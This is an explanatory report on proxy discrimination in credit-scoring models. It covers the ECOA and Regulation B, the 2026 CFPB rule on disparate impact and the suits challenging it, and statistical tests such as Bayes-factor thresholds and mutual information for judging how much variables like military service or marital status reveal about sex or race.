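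The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency. A borrower can therefore still ask a court to recognize such claims, despite the new rule. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a borrower who wins that argument could still recover nothing.

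### The lawsuits and the other laws

On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced the first suit against the rule, in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, another nonprofit, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the companies sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

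The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The suit also challenges the rule's limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

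Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ECOA against many nonbank lenders, no longer enforces disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which administers the act, can change its regulations on disparate-impact claims, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*. A company that uses the same variable in its mortgage and car-loan models can therefore face a disparate-impact claim over the mortgage model, while a federal rule supports its defense of the car-loan model. Mortgage applicants cannot bring a disparate-impact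 claim under the act over a variable that stands in for marital status or age, because the act covers neither.

States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did when it settled with a student-loan company over the company's scoring model. New Jersey has gone further by adopting a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, has asked a federal court to strike down the rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits. If the argument succeeds, it could threaten similar rules in other states.

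European Union law is stricter about proxies than US law. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination in goods and services, including credit. This occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none, whereas in the US the challenger has to find the better alternative. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and at about eye level elsewhere, which it said was to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason for the practice, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The woman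 who complained was not Roma, so by the same reasoning a white resident of Northside could challenge a lender that refused the whole district.

### Three tests that would measure proxies directly

Intent is hard to prove, and a disparity can arise without any proxy. Fagan considers three tests that would examine the variables themselves. They rely on "proxy power", which combines how strongly a model's variables correlate with a protected class and how much they contribute to the prediction.

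The bluntest approach is to ban proxies. Fagan thinks a general ban makes little sense and would prohibit only perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for a protected class. If everyone in Northside were Black and everyone in Southside white, a lender could not use an applicant's district, whatever the lender's intentions. Lenders could still use ordinary variables such as income and credit scores.

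For everything else, Fagan prefers a comparative test, which forbids a model if another predicts equally well with less proxy power. In Fagan's example, one model uses a credit score, income and age, and the other uses an online shopper's "digital footprint", such as the type of device and the time of day. Both predict repayment with 95% accuracy. Race indirectly explains 8% of the variation in repayment in the credit-score model and 5% in the digital-footprint model, so the lender would have to use the digital-footprint model. The test resembles the last step of an impact case, except that it compares the models' proxy power instead of their approval rates.

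The test depends on a sound measure of proxy power, and one of the measures Fagan suggests can give the wrong answer. The tester notes the model's R-squared, the share of the variation in repayment that the model explains, then adds race and sees how much R-squared rises. A small rise is supposed to indicate little proxy power. In the original Northside example, if savings explain the defaults, adding race raises R-squared from 0.7% to 1.1%. If the town were completely segregated, adding race would not raise R-squared at all, because district would already contain the same information. A perfect proxy would therefore appear to have no proxy power. Fagan's other suggestion, multiplying each variable's correlation with race by its importance in the model, avoids this mistake, though Fagan warns that it can be inaccurate too.

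The third test caps how much R-squared may rise when race is added to a model. Fagan uses a cap of five percentage points as an example. A model with a six-point rise would fail and one with a four-point rise would pass, even if the failing model were slightly more accurate. Courts would ignore differences between models below the cap, and lenders could stop searching once they had found a model that passed. This would avoid much argument over small differences, but a five-point cap would be far too high for Northside. Its model refuses most Black applicants and few white ones, yet adding race raises R-squared by only 0.4 points because individual defaults are so hard to predict.

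Neither the comparative test nor the cap depends on a lender's intent, so the ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it, does not support them. It is more likely to support a ban on near-perfect substitutes for a protected characteristic, if courts are willing to infer intent from a lender's knowing use of such a substitute.

Each of the tests is harder to apply when a model affects several protected classes. Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which are predictive only because they reveal divorce. The bank finds that military service predicts default just as well and has no connection with marital status, so it switches. But most veterans are men, so the bank may have replaced a proxy for marital status with a proxy for sex. Fagan suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power across the classes, though that model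 could still leave one class worse off than before.

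## Military service, marital status, income and other variables that stand in for sex or race

Fagan's hypothetical bank replaced two proxies for divorce with military service, which may be a proxy for sex. How bad this change is depends on who serves in the armed forces and whether veterans repay their debts differently from other people. The same two questions apply to marital status, income and several less obvious variables, and most of the answers come from law and social history.

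### Military service

About nine in ten US veterans are men. Federal law capped women at 2% of the regular forces until 1967, and the draft, which ended in 1973, applied only to men. Women now make up nearly a fifth of active-duty personnel, so the male share of veterans is slowly falling.

Military service is strong evidence that an applicant is a man, but a lack of service is only weak evidence that an applicant is a woman, because most men have not served either. Only about 7% of US adults are veterans, and learning that an applicant is not one raises the chance that the applicant is a woman from about 51% to 54%. A model that awarded points for service would help roughly one man in eight and one woman in 70.

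Military service is a weak proxy for race in the United States. Steady pay and money for college attract recruits with fewer alternatives, and Black people are somewhat overrepresented on active duty, at about 17% of personnel compared with 14% of the population. Their share of veterans is close to their share of the population.

In Israel, military service tracks ethnicity. The law requires most Jewish men and women to serve, along with Druze men, but the army does not call up most Arab citizens, who are about a fifth of the population. Deferments for religious study also kept ultra-Orthodox Jews out of the army for decades, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the government had no legal basis for continuing them. Because service is so common among other Israelis, an applicant who has not served is more likely to belong to one of these groups. A lender that gave points for service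 would give them less often to Arab and ultra-Orthodox applicants.

The link between military service and repayment is less clear. Active-duty members have a reliable salary and can lose a security clearance over serious debts. They also move often, and many are young with short credit histories. Home loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs have tended to default less often than those insured by the Federal Housing Administration, even though many veterans put no money down. But the department also checks how much income borrowers have left after paying their bills, which may explain the better record.

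Fagan concedes that military service would probably correlate with marital status if both predicted default equally well. The two are in fact connected. The US military pays a larger housing allowance to members with dependents, and service members tend to marry young.

Military status is not a protected class under the ECOA, but other laws give service members some protection. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act caps interest at 6% on debts that members took on before active duty, and lenders may not refuse credit because a member has used that right. The Military Lending Act caps the annual rate at 36% on many other loans to active-duty members and their dependents. Some states, including New York, prohibit credit discrimination based on military status. Lenders often have to find out whether a borrower is serving to comply with the federal caps, so they may already have this information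 when they build a model.

### Marital status

The ECOA protects marital status directly, so a lender cannot defend its use by showing that it reveals nothing about sex. Where a lender may ask about marital status, as with mortgages and joint accounts, the CFPB allows only the terms married, unmarried and separated. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender use the answer to work out its legal rights, for example whether state law gives a spouse an interest in the house that secures the loan. Otherwise the lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, and it may not treat joint applicants differently based on whether they are married to each other.

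Regulation B's short list of marital-status terms also happens to conceal information about sex. About three in four widowed Americans are women, because women tend to outlive their husbands, but the regulation groups widowed applicants with single and divorced ones as "unmarried." The term "married" reveals almost nothing about an applicant's sex, because nearly every US marriage joins a man and a woman.

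The labels "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex almost completely. *Adult*, a file of 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, has a column for household role whose values include "husband" and "wife". Anyone who deletes the sex column can therefore still infer the sex of nearly every married person living with a spouse. A form that asks for the name of an applicant's wife is almost as revealing, since only about 1% of married couples are same-sex.

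Marital status is a stronger proxy for race than for sex. Roughly a third of Black adults in the United States are married, compared with about half of white adults. Sociologists disagree about the causes, but many cite unemployment and imprisonment among Black men, which reduce the number of potential husbands with a steady income.

Marital status can also predict default. Fagan cites evidence that divorced people default more often than married people. Divorce can leave a household with one income instead of two, and a married borrower who loses a job may have a spouse who still earns. But money trouble can break up marriages, and in that case missed payments and rising debts would show the risk before the divorce did.

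Before 1974, lenders treated marriage as a sign of credit risk, particularly in women. Many assumed that a married woman would have children, stop working and fail to repay. *A Fresh Look At The Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Reizenstein, 1981) reports that some demanded a sworn statement that she would not endanger her ability to repay by having children. In Utah, an advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that creditors generally made women, but not men, reapply when they married, often in the husband's name. Lenders also commonly discounted working women's wages, even when the women were the main earners (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2012).

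The figures that critics cited showed single women defaulting less often than single men. Reizenstein reports a 1964 study in which 176 of 8,795 accounts held by single men defaulted, or 2%, compared with 33 of 4,337 held by single women, or about 0.8%. The comparison does not support the belief that single women were worse risks, although it may understate their risk because lenders screened them more strictly and the riskier ones never got accounts.

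A model without a column for sex can also treat marital status differently for men and women. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examined such a model, fitted to Taiwanese credit-card data, and found that marital status counted for more in its predictions for women than for men. The difference was only just larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference for age was far larger.

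### A dataset that combined sex and marital status

Much research on proxies uses the German credit data, a file of 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany in the 1970s. A single field combines sex with marital status, and for decades the documentation gave the wrong meanings for most of the codes. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019.

| Code | Loans | Original meaning | Corrected meaning |
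|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Single man, or woman who is or has been married |
| 3 | 548 | Single man | Married or widowed man |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed man | Single woman |

Under the original meanings of the codes, the file contained 690 men and 310 women. Under the corrected meanings, it contains 598 men, 92 women and 310 borrowers whose sex is unknown. Researchers who used the original meanings to compare the sexes therefore counted single men as women and single women as men.

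The error can also create a false proxy, because the old codes leave no single women in the file. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy as a variable that lets someone infer the protected class with certainty in some context. Its example uses a rule learned from the German data, that no woman in the file is both single and borrowing for a car. In the example, an applicant called Yahya is approved partly because he is single and wants a car. The explanation for his approval never mentions sex, but under the rule it could apply only to a man.

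The logic is sound, and it shows how two harmless facts can form a complex proxy. But the rule is doubtful, because the corrected file includes 92 single women, some of whom may well have been borrowing for cars.

### Income

Income is more obviously relevant to repayment than any other variable in this group, since people repay most loans out of it. It also differs by race and sex. According to the Census Bureau, median household income in 2024 was about $56,000 for Black households, $71,000 for Hispanic households, $92,500 for non-Hispanic white households and $122,000 for Asian households. Among people who worked full time all year, the median woman earned about 81% as much as the median man.

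These gaps have several causes, including differences in education and occupation, employer discrimination, and the number of earners in a household. Women also lose earnings when they cut their hours or change jobs to look after children. But the income distributions overlap heavily. More than a quarter of Black households have incomes above the white median, so a guess at race from income alone would often be wrong.

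A weak proxy can have a large impact when a model gives it a lot of weight, as the old commentary's example of a minimum income for an overdraft showed. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) applied a simple scorecard that included income to US census survey data from 2002 to 2020. Races with lower incomes would generally have received lower scores. This follows almost automatically from scoring income and does not show that the scores were wrong about anyone's ability to repay.

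Regulation B lets lenders use total income but restricts how they treat particular kinds of income, each of which is especially common in some protected class.

- Part-time work: roughly three in five part-time workers in the United States are women. A lender may consider how much an applicant earns and how long the earnings are likely to last, but it may not discount them because the job is part-time.
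- Alimony and child support: most recipients are women, partly because about four in five parents who live with their children apart from the other parent are mothers. If an applicant relies on such payments, the lender must count them to the extent that they are likely to arrive consistently. It can look at whether there is a court order, how regular past payments have been and whether the former spouse has good credit.
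- Pensions and other retirement benefits: these go mainly to older people, and the lender may not discount them either.
- Public assistance: this is a protected class in itself. A lender may still ask how long the applicant will remain eligible, for example when a benefit will stop because a child grows up, and whether it could collect from the benefit after a default.

These rules limit what a statistical model can do. Suppose that, among past borrowers with a total income of $30,000, 9% of part-time workers and 6% of full-time workers defaulted. Standard fitting would give part-time work a negative weight. Regulation B forbids this because it requires lenders to judge the reliability of part-time income from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group averages. Someone who has held the same part-time job for eight years should not lose points because other part-time workers lost their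 jobs.

Applicants can also withhold some of this information. Before asking whether income comes from alimony or child support, a lender must explain that applicants need not reveal such income unless they want the lender to consider it. An applicant who leaves it out reveals less about her sex and marital status, but the lender may underestimate her income.

### The telephone listing

Regulation B lets a lender consider whether there is a telephone in an applicant's home, but not whether there is a telephone listing in the applicant's name. Regulations rarely split a single variable into permitted and prohibited parts like this.

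When most homes had a single landline, the telephone directory usually listed it under one name, generally the husband's for married couples. Suppose 100 couples each have a telephone, with 95 listed under the husband's name and 5 under the wife's. A scorecard that gives points for a listing in the applicant's name would give them to 95 husbands and 5 wives, even though the lender could reach all 200 people by telephone and all of them live in households that pay a telephone bill. Giving points for a telephone in the home instead would treat husbands and wives alike and keep most of the variable's value for predicting repayment.

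The first draft of Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent to lenders as *Proposed New Regulation B Implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1975), did not include the rule on telephone listings. Its 17 prohibited practices included giving points for sex or marital status and asking about birth control. However, a scorecard could still penalize married women by scoring telephone listings, without breaking the proposed ban on scoring marital status.

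In Kansas, another advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found in 1974 that credit bureaus automatically filed married women's credit histories under their husbands' names unless the women asked them not to. A woman who had paid the household's bills for 20 years could appear to have no credit history. Today, a lender that considers credit history must include accounts that the applicant shares with a spouse. The lender must also consider an account in the name of a spouse or former spouse if the applicant asks and can show that it reflects the applicant's own creditworthiness.

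Directory listings hardly matter now that most people use mobile phones, but some lenders consider records of rent, utility and telephone payments. If couples still put most household bills in one partner's name, those records could stand in for sex, as directory listings did, and the rule on telephone listings would not cover an electricity account.

### School default rates and the Earnest settlement

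A variable can also describe the people around an applicant. The US Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, which is the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting to repay them. Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, had used this rate to score applicants. In July 2025, it paid $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), but denied breaking the law.

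According to the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest used the rate in its model for refinancing student loans until September 2017. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in approvals and in loan terms, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

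A school's default rate can track race because US colleges differ greatly in their racial make-up and in their students' family wealth. Black students borrow more on average and have less family money to fall back on, so a college that enrolls many of them may have a high default rate even if it teaches well. A lender that uses this rate then scores each new applicant from the school partly on how often its former students defaulted.

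A college's default rate might still help predict repayment, because a high rate can be a sign that many students drop out or that employers place little value on the degree. But refinancing applicants have usually finished studying and started work, and the lender can see their income and payment record. Two nurses with the same salary, debts and payment record would get different scores because former students of one nurse's college defaulted more often.

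People, not a machine-learning method, chose this variable. The settlement document describes the early model as a scorecard whose designers picked variables and weights they thought would predict default. Neither side published figures on how well the rate predicted default among Earnest's own customers or on the size of the racial gap, and no court ruled on the allegations. The case therefore shows which variables a state may challenge, but it does not settle whether this one was a proxy for race in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

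Earnest agreed not to use the school default rate or a school's rank in any future model, and to test its models every year. It also agreed not to automatically reject non-citizens without a green card, as it had done until June 2023. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status, but the attorney general objected that Earnest turned these applicants away before looking at their ability to repay.

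Massachusetts argued that each use of the default rate violated the ECOA and therefore also violated a state consumer-protection law. The 2026 change to the federal rules weakens that argument, but the state also called the practice unfair under its own law, which the change did not amend.

### How the variables compare

The table ranks seven of these variables by how much they reveal about sex or race and by how relevant they are to repayment, with 1 the highest. No study has measured them all on a common scale, so both rankings are judgments based on the facts above. The repayment ranking assumes that the lender already has the applicant's income and payment record.

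| Variable | How revealing | How relevant to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| "Husband" or "wife" | 1: sex, almost always | 7: adds nothing to "married" |
| Alimony received | 2: a past marriage, and usually sex | 2: part of the income that repays the loan |
| Having served in the US forces | 3: sex, about nine times in ten | 5: uncertain |
| Telephone listing in own name (1970s) | 4: sex, among married applicants | 6: little beyond having a telephone |
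| School default rate | 5: race, to an unknown degree | 4: some, but mostly about other people |
| Marital status | 6: race moderately, sex slightly | 3: some, mainly through divorce |
| Income | 7: race and sex, both weakly | 1: the main source of repayment |

Lenders can most easily give up variables that reveal a lot about an applicant's sex or race but do little to predict repayment. For example, a lender that may ask about marriage loses nothing by replacing "husband" with "married". Alimony is much harder to give up because it is among the most informative variables about both sex and repayment. A lender that ignored it to avoid inferring sex would understate divorced women's income and refuse more of them, which is why Regulation B requires lenders to count it.

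A variable that is only weakly correlated with sex can still contribute to a model treating men and women differently. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, looked for the variables responsible for such differences. Some were strongly correlated with sex or default, but others were only weakly correlated with either. Purely financial variables can also contain information about sex. In the Taiwanese data, the credit limit and the latest bill contributed most to predicting default, and they also contained substantial information about sex.

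## Tests of how much a variable reveals about the protected class

Nobody has measured military service, alimony and similar variables on one scale, so ranking them by how much they reveal takes judgment. Several statistics that measure proxy capacity could provide a scale, and they require a set of applicants whose class the tester knows. The most familiar ones are averages over all applicants, so they can be low even when one value of the variable reveals some applicants' class almost with certainty.

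### Measuring the link between military service and sex

Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 10% of the men and 1% of the women have served in the armed forces.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Did not serve | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |

Of the 110 applicants who served, 100 (91%) are men. Service is ten times as common among the men as among the women, so the Bayes factor for service is 10. An applicant who served is very probably a man, but one who did not serve could easily be a man or a woman.

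The standard measure for two numerical variables is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and captures straight-line relationships. Tschantz notes that outliers call for Spearman's version, which compares ranks. For categories such as occupation, testers often use Cramér's V, which compares the actual counts with the counts they would expect if the variable and the class were unrelated:

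V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of applicants, k is the number of categories in the variable with fewer categories, and χ² is the sum of (actual − expected)² / expected over the cells of the table. If service had nothing to do with sex, we would expect 55 of the 110 applicants who served to be men. The actual count in each of the four cells differs from the expected count by 45, so χ² = 45²/55 + 45²/55 + 45²/945 + 45²/945, or 77.9. V is √(77.9/2,000), or about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. When both variables have two values, as here, Pearson's correlation has the same absolute value as V.

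Mutual information measures how much a variable reduces uncertainty about the class:

I = Σ p(x, z) ln( p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) )

The sum runs over every combination of a value x and a class z, and p(x, z) is the share of applicants with that combination. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Before the lender knows anything about an applicant, uncertainty about sex is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing whether the applicant served reduces that uncertainty by 0.022 nats, or about 3%.

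To get the AUC, the tester pairs every man with every woman. In 9.9% of the pairs only the man served, in 0.9% only the woman did, and the remaining 89.2% are ties. The AUC is the share of pairs in which only the man served plus half the share of ties, which comes to 0.545.

Credit modellers also use information value to measure how much a variable reveals about a protected class. To test a variable against sex, they take each of its values and subtract the share of women who have it from the share of men who have it. They multiply the difference by the logarithm of the ratio of the men's share to the women's, then add up the products. Military service scores 0.22, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.3 as a strong predictor.

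### Why averages miss a revealing value

In the earlier credit score example, half the applicants were Black, and 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants scored below 660. The table compares that score with military service.

| Measure | Military service and sex | Score below 660 and race |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.60 |
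| Information value | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Highest group share for any value | 91% | 60% |
| Highest Bayes factor | 10 | 1.5 |

The two variables have nearly the same Cramér's V and mutual information, and the credit score ranks as more revealing by AUC, because 94.5% of applicants have not served. Knowing that an applicant has not served raises the chance that the applicant is a woman only from 50% to 52%, which is about 0.001 nats of information. For the 5.5% who served, the variable gives 0.39 nats, more than half the maximum. The average over all applicants is 0.022 nats.

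The averages are a fair summary of how well a lender could guess the sex of all its applicants. They also reflect scale, since a model that rewards service affects only 110 people in 2,000, while one that penalizes low credit scores affects half of all applicants. But a tester looking for disguised disparate treatment has reason to care about a small group. A tree-based model can split applicants on exactly the value that identifies that group, and a lender that treats 110 people differently because they are nearly all men has still treated them differently because of sex.

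### Testing the most revealing value

Sharma, in a paper from November 2026, proposes a test that ignores the average. The tester picks a protected group and divides the variable into regions. Each category of a categorical variable is a region, and a numerical variable might have ten regions with a tenth of the applicants in each. The tester then finds the group's share in every region and compares the highest share with a threshold:

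T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the Bayes factor at which the lender wants to flag a variable.

The formula is Bayes' rule. The odds that an applicant belongs to the group start at π/(1 − π), and learning that the applicant falls in a region multiplies those odds by the region's Bayes factor. T is the group share in a region whose Bayes factor is B. In the military example, half of the applicants are men, so the starting odds that an applicant is a man are 1. If the lender sets B at 19, T is 95%, and military service passes because only 91% of those who served are men. If the lender sets B at 3, T is 75% and military service fails.

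A simpler rule would flag any value if at least 95% of the applicants who have it belong to the group, whatever the group's size. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, this rule also requires a Bayes factor of 19, but it requires about 614 for a group that makes up 3% and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. If a value were 100 times as common in the 3% group as among everyone else, the group would make up 76% of the applicants with that value, so it would not be flagged. A value only five times as common in the 80% group as among everyone else would be flagged. The rule therefore protects majorities far better than the minorities that discrimination law is mostly concerned with.

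Fixing B also has a drawback, because a value can be flagged even when most people who have it are outside the group. With B at 19, the threshold for the 3% group is 37%. It is debatable whether a value at that threshold "reveals" membership. It raises the odds of membership as much as a 95% share does for a group that makes up half of applicants, but anyone who used it to guess that a person belonged to the group would usually be wrong.

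The test also looks only for values that are unusually common in a protected group, so it can miss harm done with a value that few or none of the group's members have. Weerts and colleagues discuss places where same-sex couples cannot marry. Suppose that in such a place 5% of applicants are gay, none of them has ever married, and 30% of the other applicants have never married either. A lender that approves only people who have been married would turn away every gay applicant. But "never married" has a Bayes factor of 3.3, because many other applicants have never married, and 15% of never-married applicants are gay. With B at 19 the threshold is 50%, so marital status would pass. A tester could catch this by also checking whether any value has almost no members of the group.

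### Results on synthetic and census data

Sharma compared the test with five other measures on 10,000 synthetic records, 20% of which belonged to the protected group. Three variables were linked to the group. The first was a smooth ramp, in which the group's share rises steadily with the variable. The second was a local pocket, in which the share jumps in one tenth of the records near the middle of the range. The third was a yes-or-no variable with a "yes" for only 1% of records. Sharma varied the strength of the link, measured by the Bayes factor in the most revealing region. Two other variables had no link with the group and served as controls.

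| Variable and strength | Highest share | Mutual information | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, 2 | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ramp, 100 | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Pocket, 100 | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Rare value, 100 | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Distance correlation is a variant that can also detect curved relationships. Having the rare value multiplies the odds of membership by 100, yet its mutual information and Cramér's V are about the same as those of a ramp that at most doubles the odds. The three strong variables score close together only on the highest share.

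The new test has less of an advantage for the pocket. Correlation misses the pocket because members of the group have neither higher nor lower values on average, but Cramér's V and mutual information detect it clearly. The AUC misses it partly because Sharma scored numerical variables by their raw values. A tester who first estimated the group's share in each tenth of the records, and then ranked people by that share, would get an AUC of about 0.74 instead of 0.52. The experiment's design also favours the new test, because the strength that Sharma varied is the quantity the test measures.

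With B at 19, the threshold in this experiment was 0.826. For variables whose true strength was exactly 19, the test's average reading was 0.81 for the ramp, 0.78 for the pocket and 0.74 for the rare value, so the test would tend to miss proxies of that strength. At a strength of 40, all three averages were above 0.826.

Sharma also ran the test on *Adult*, the 1994 census file in which household role includes "husband" and "wife", again with B set to 19. The Bayes factors below are cautious estimates that allow for sampling error.

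| Value and group | People with the value | Group share | Bayes factor | Mutual information | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband, men | 19,716 | 100% | 2,502 | 0.225 | Yes |
| Wife, women | 2,331 | 99.9% | 667 | 0.055 | Yes |
| Works in a private household, women | 242 | 94% | 21 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Married to a civilian, men | 22,379 | 89% | 3.8 | 0.101 | No |
| Born in the Philippines, Asian or Pacific Islander | 295 | 95% | 362 | 0.019 | Yes |
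| Born in the United States, Asian or Pacific Islander | 43,832 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.035 | No |
| Born in Ecuador, "other" race | 45 | 27% | 25 | 0.001 | Yes |

Ranking variables by mutual information gives a quite different order. Birth in the United States scores higher than birth in the Philippines as an indicator of whether someone is Asian, because mutual information counts evidence against membership in a group as well as evidence for it. Being married scores about 25 times as high as working in a private household, though it is much weaker evidence of a person's sex.

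Weerts and colleagues had already used mutual information to examine *Adult*, scoring whole variables instead of single values. Household role had the highest score for sex, at 0.271, and country of birth had the highest for race, at 0.094. Recalculating the score for sex from their counts shows that it is in nats, so the maximum for sex in this file is 0.64, not 1 as they state. Household role therefore removes over 40% of the uncertainty about sex. They found the revealing values by reading the table of counts, which shows 19,715 men and one woman among the husbands. This works well for a variable with six categories but is impractical for a lender with hundreds of variables.

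Even a high group share may not satisfy a court. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), which concerned a Danish car-finance company, the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that everyone born in a given country has the same ethnic origin. A value like birth in Ecuador, which the test flags at a group share of 27%, would be even harder to present as a proxy for race.

### How the tester's choices affect the result

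Dividing a variable's values into small regions can reveal small groups of applicants who mostly belong to one class, but it also produces high shares of one class by chance. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 applicants, half men, by a variable unrelated to sex and divides them into 200 regions of five. About six of the regions will contain only men. With ten regions of 100, the highest share of men will typically be around 58%.

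Large regions, by contrast, can dilute a pocket. In the synthetic data, the pocket filled exactly one of the test's ten regions. If a boundary had cut the strongest pocket in half, each half would have shared a region with ordinary records, and the group's share in each region would have been about 54%, well below the threshold. Sharma suggests using overlapping regions, which would require many more comparisons.

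Sharma's main safeguard against chance findings is to compare the threshold with a cautious estimate of each region's share, which the true share should exceed 95% of the time. For a region with five men out of five, the cautious estimate is about 69%, too low to flag the variable even with B at 3. In the *Adult* results, Sharma also ignored values with fewer than 30 people. This excluded birth in Laos, although all 23 people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander.

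A lender may check hundreds of variables against several groups. If a tester checks for correlation at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated variables will appear linked to the class. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor has so many measures and populations to choose from that almost any variable can be called a proxy. Retesting each flagged variable on new data removes many of the false alarms.

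Statistical significance is a poor guide to how much a variable reveals about the protected class. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* makes the general point that a large enough sample will make any gap significant, while a small one can leave a serious gap undetected. Suppose 51% of men and 50% of women have some trait. Cramér's V is 0.01, and the trait is almost useless for guessing a person's sex. The difference would not be significant with 10,000 applicants, but it would be highly significant with a million. The paper recommends setting the acceptable gap before running the test.

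How much a variable reveals about a protected class depends on the population. The *Adult* dataset contains 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives, although the United States had about as many wives as husbands. Being married therefore looks like fair evidence of being a man in this dataset, but it would be almost no evidence in the national population. A lender should measure how much a variable reveals among its own applicants, and repeat the measurement if its applicant pool changes.

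The mathematics does not determine B, the Bayes factor above which the test flags a variable. Sharma uses 19 for the synthetic data and *Adult*, but 3 for an example with Californian census data. In that example, the test flags education because people without a high-school diploma are disproportionately likely to belong to the census category "some other race alone". The Bayes factor is 3.2, so education would have passed at 19. Sharma calls both thresholds illustrative and leaves the choice to the lender.

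One option is to use two thresholds, treating variables with Bayes factors below 3 as low risk, those with 19 or more as high risk, and the rest as medium. Military service, at 10, would be medium risk. This would fit some lenders' existing practice. A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, where red variables are banned and yellow ones need further analysis. But regulators have not said what belongs on each list, and a lender has an interest in setting the threshold B high because it could then keep more variables. Upstart, Sharma's employer, paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, including a way to adjust a flagged variable instead of deleting it. The threshold also needs to be lower when a lender has only estimates of applicants' race.

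### Predicting the class from all the inputs

Each test above examines one variable at a time, so none can detect a complex proxy. Suppose that half of a lender's male applicants have only a clothing chain's store card and the other half have only a shoe chain's, while half of the female applicants have both cards and half have neither. Each card is equally common among men and women, so all the measures above would show no link with sex, even though anyone with exactly one of the cards is a man.

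Testers usually look for such combinations by training a classifier to predict the protected class, instead of default, from all of the lender's inputs. They measure its AUC on applicants it was not trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training data. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the lender's. In the store-card example, a decision tree with two levels of splits would identify every man, but a logistic regression that used the two cards as separate inputs would do no better than guessing, since it can only add up the evidence from each card. If the lender's model is also a logistic regression of this kind, it cannot use the combination either.

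Data that seems unrelated to sex or race can help predict them. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) used 13 technical attributes of US users' web browsers, which an online lender could easily collect. Simple classifiers reached an AUC of 0.66 for identifying men and 0.68 for Black users. These classifiers could not detect combinations of attributes, so a more flexible model might have done better.

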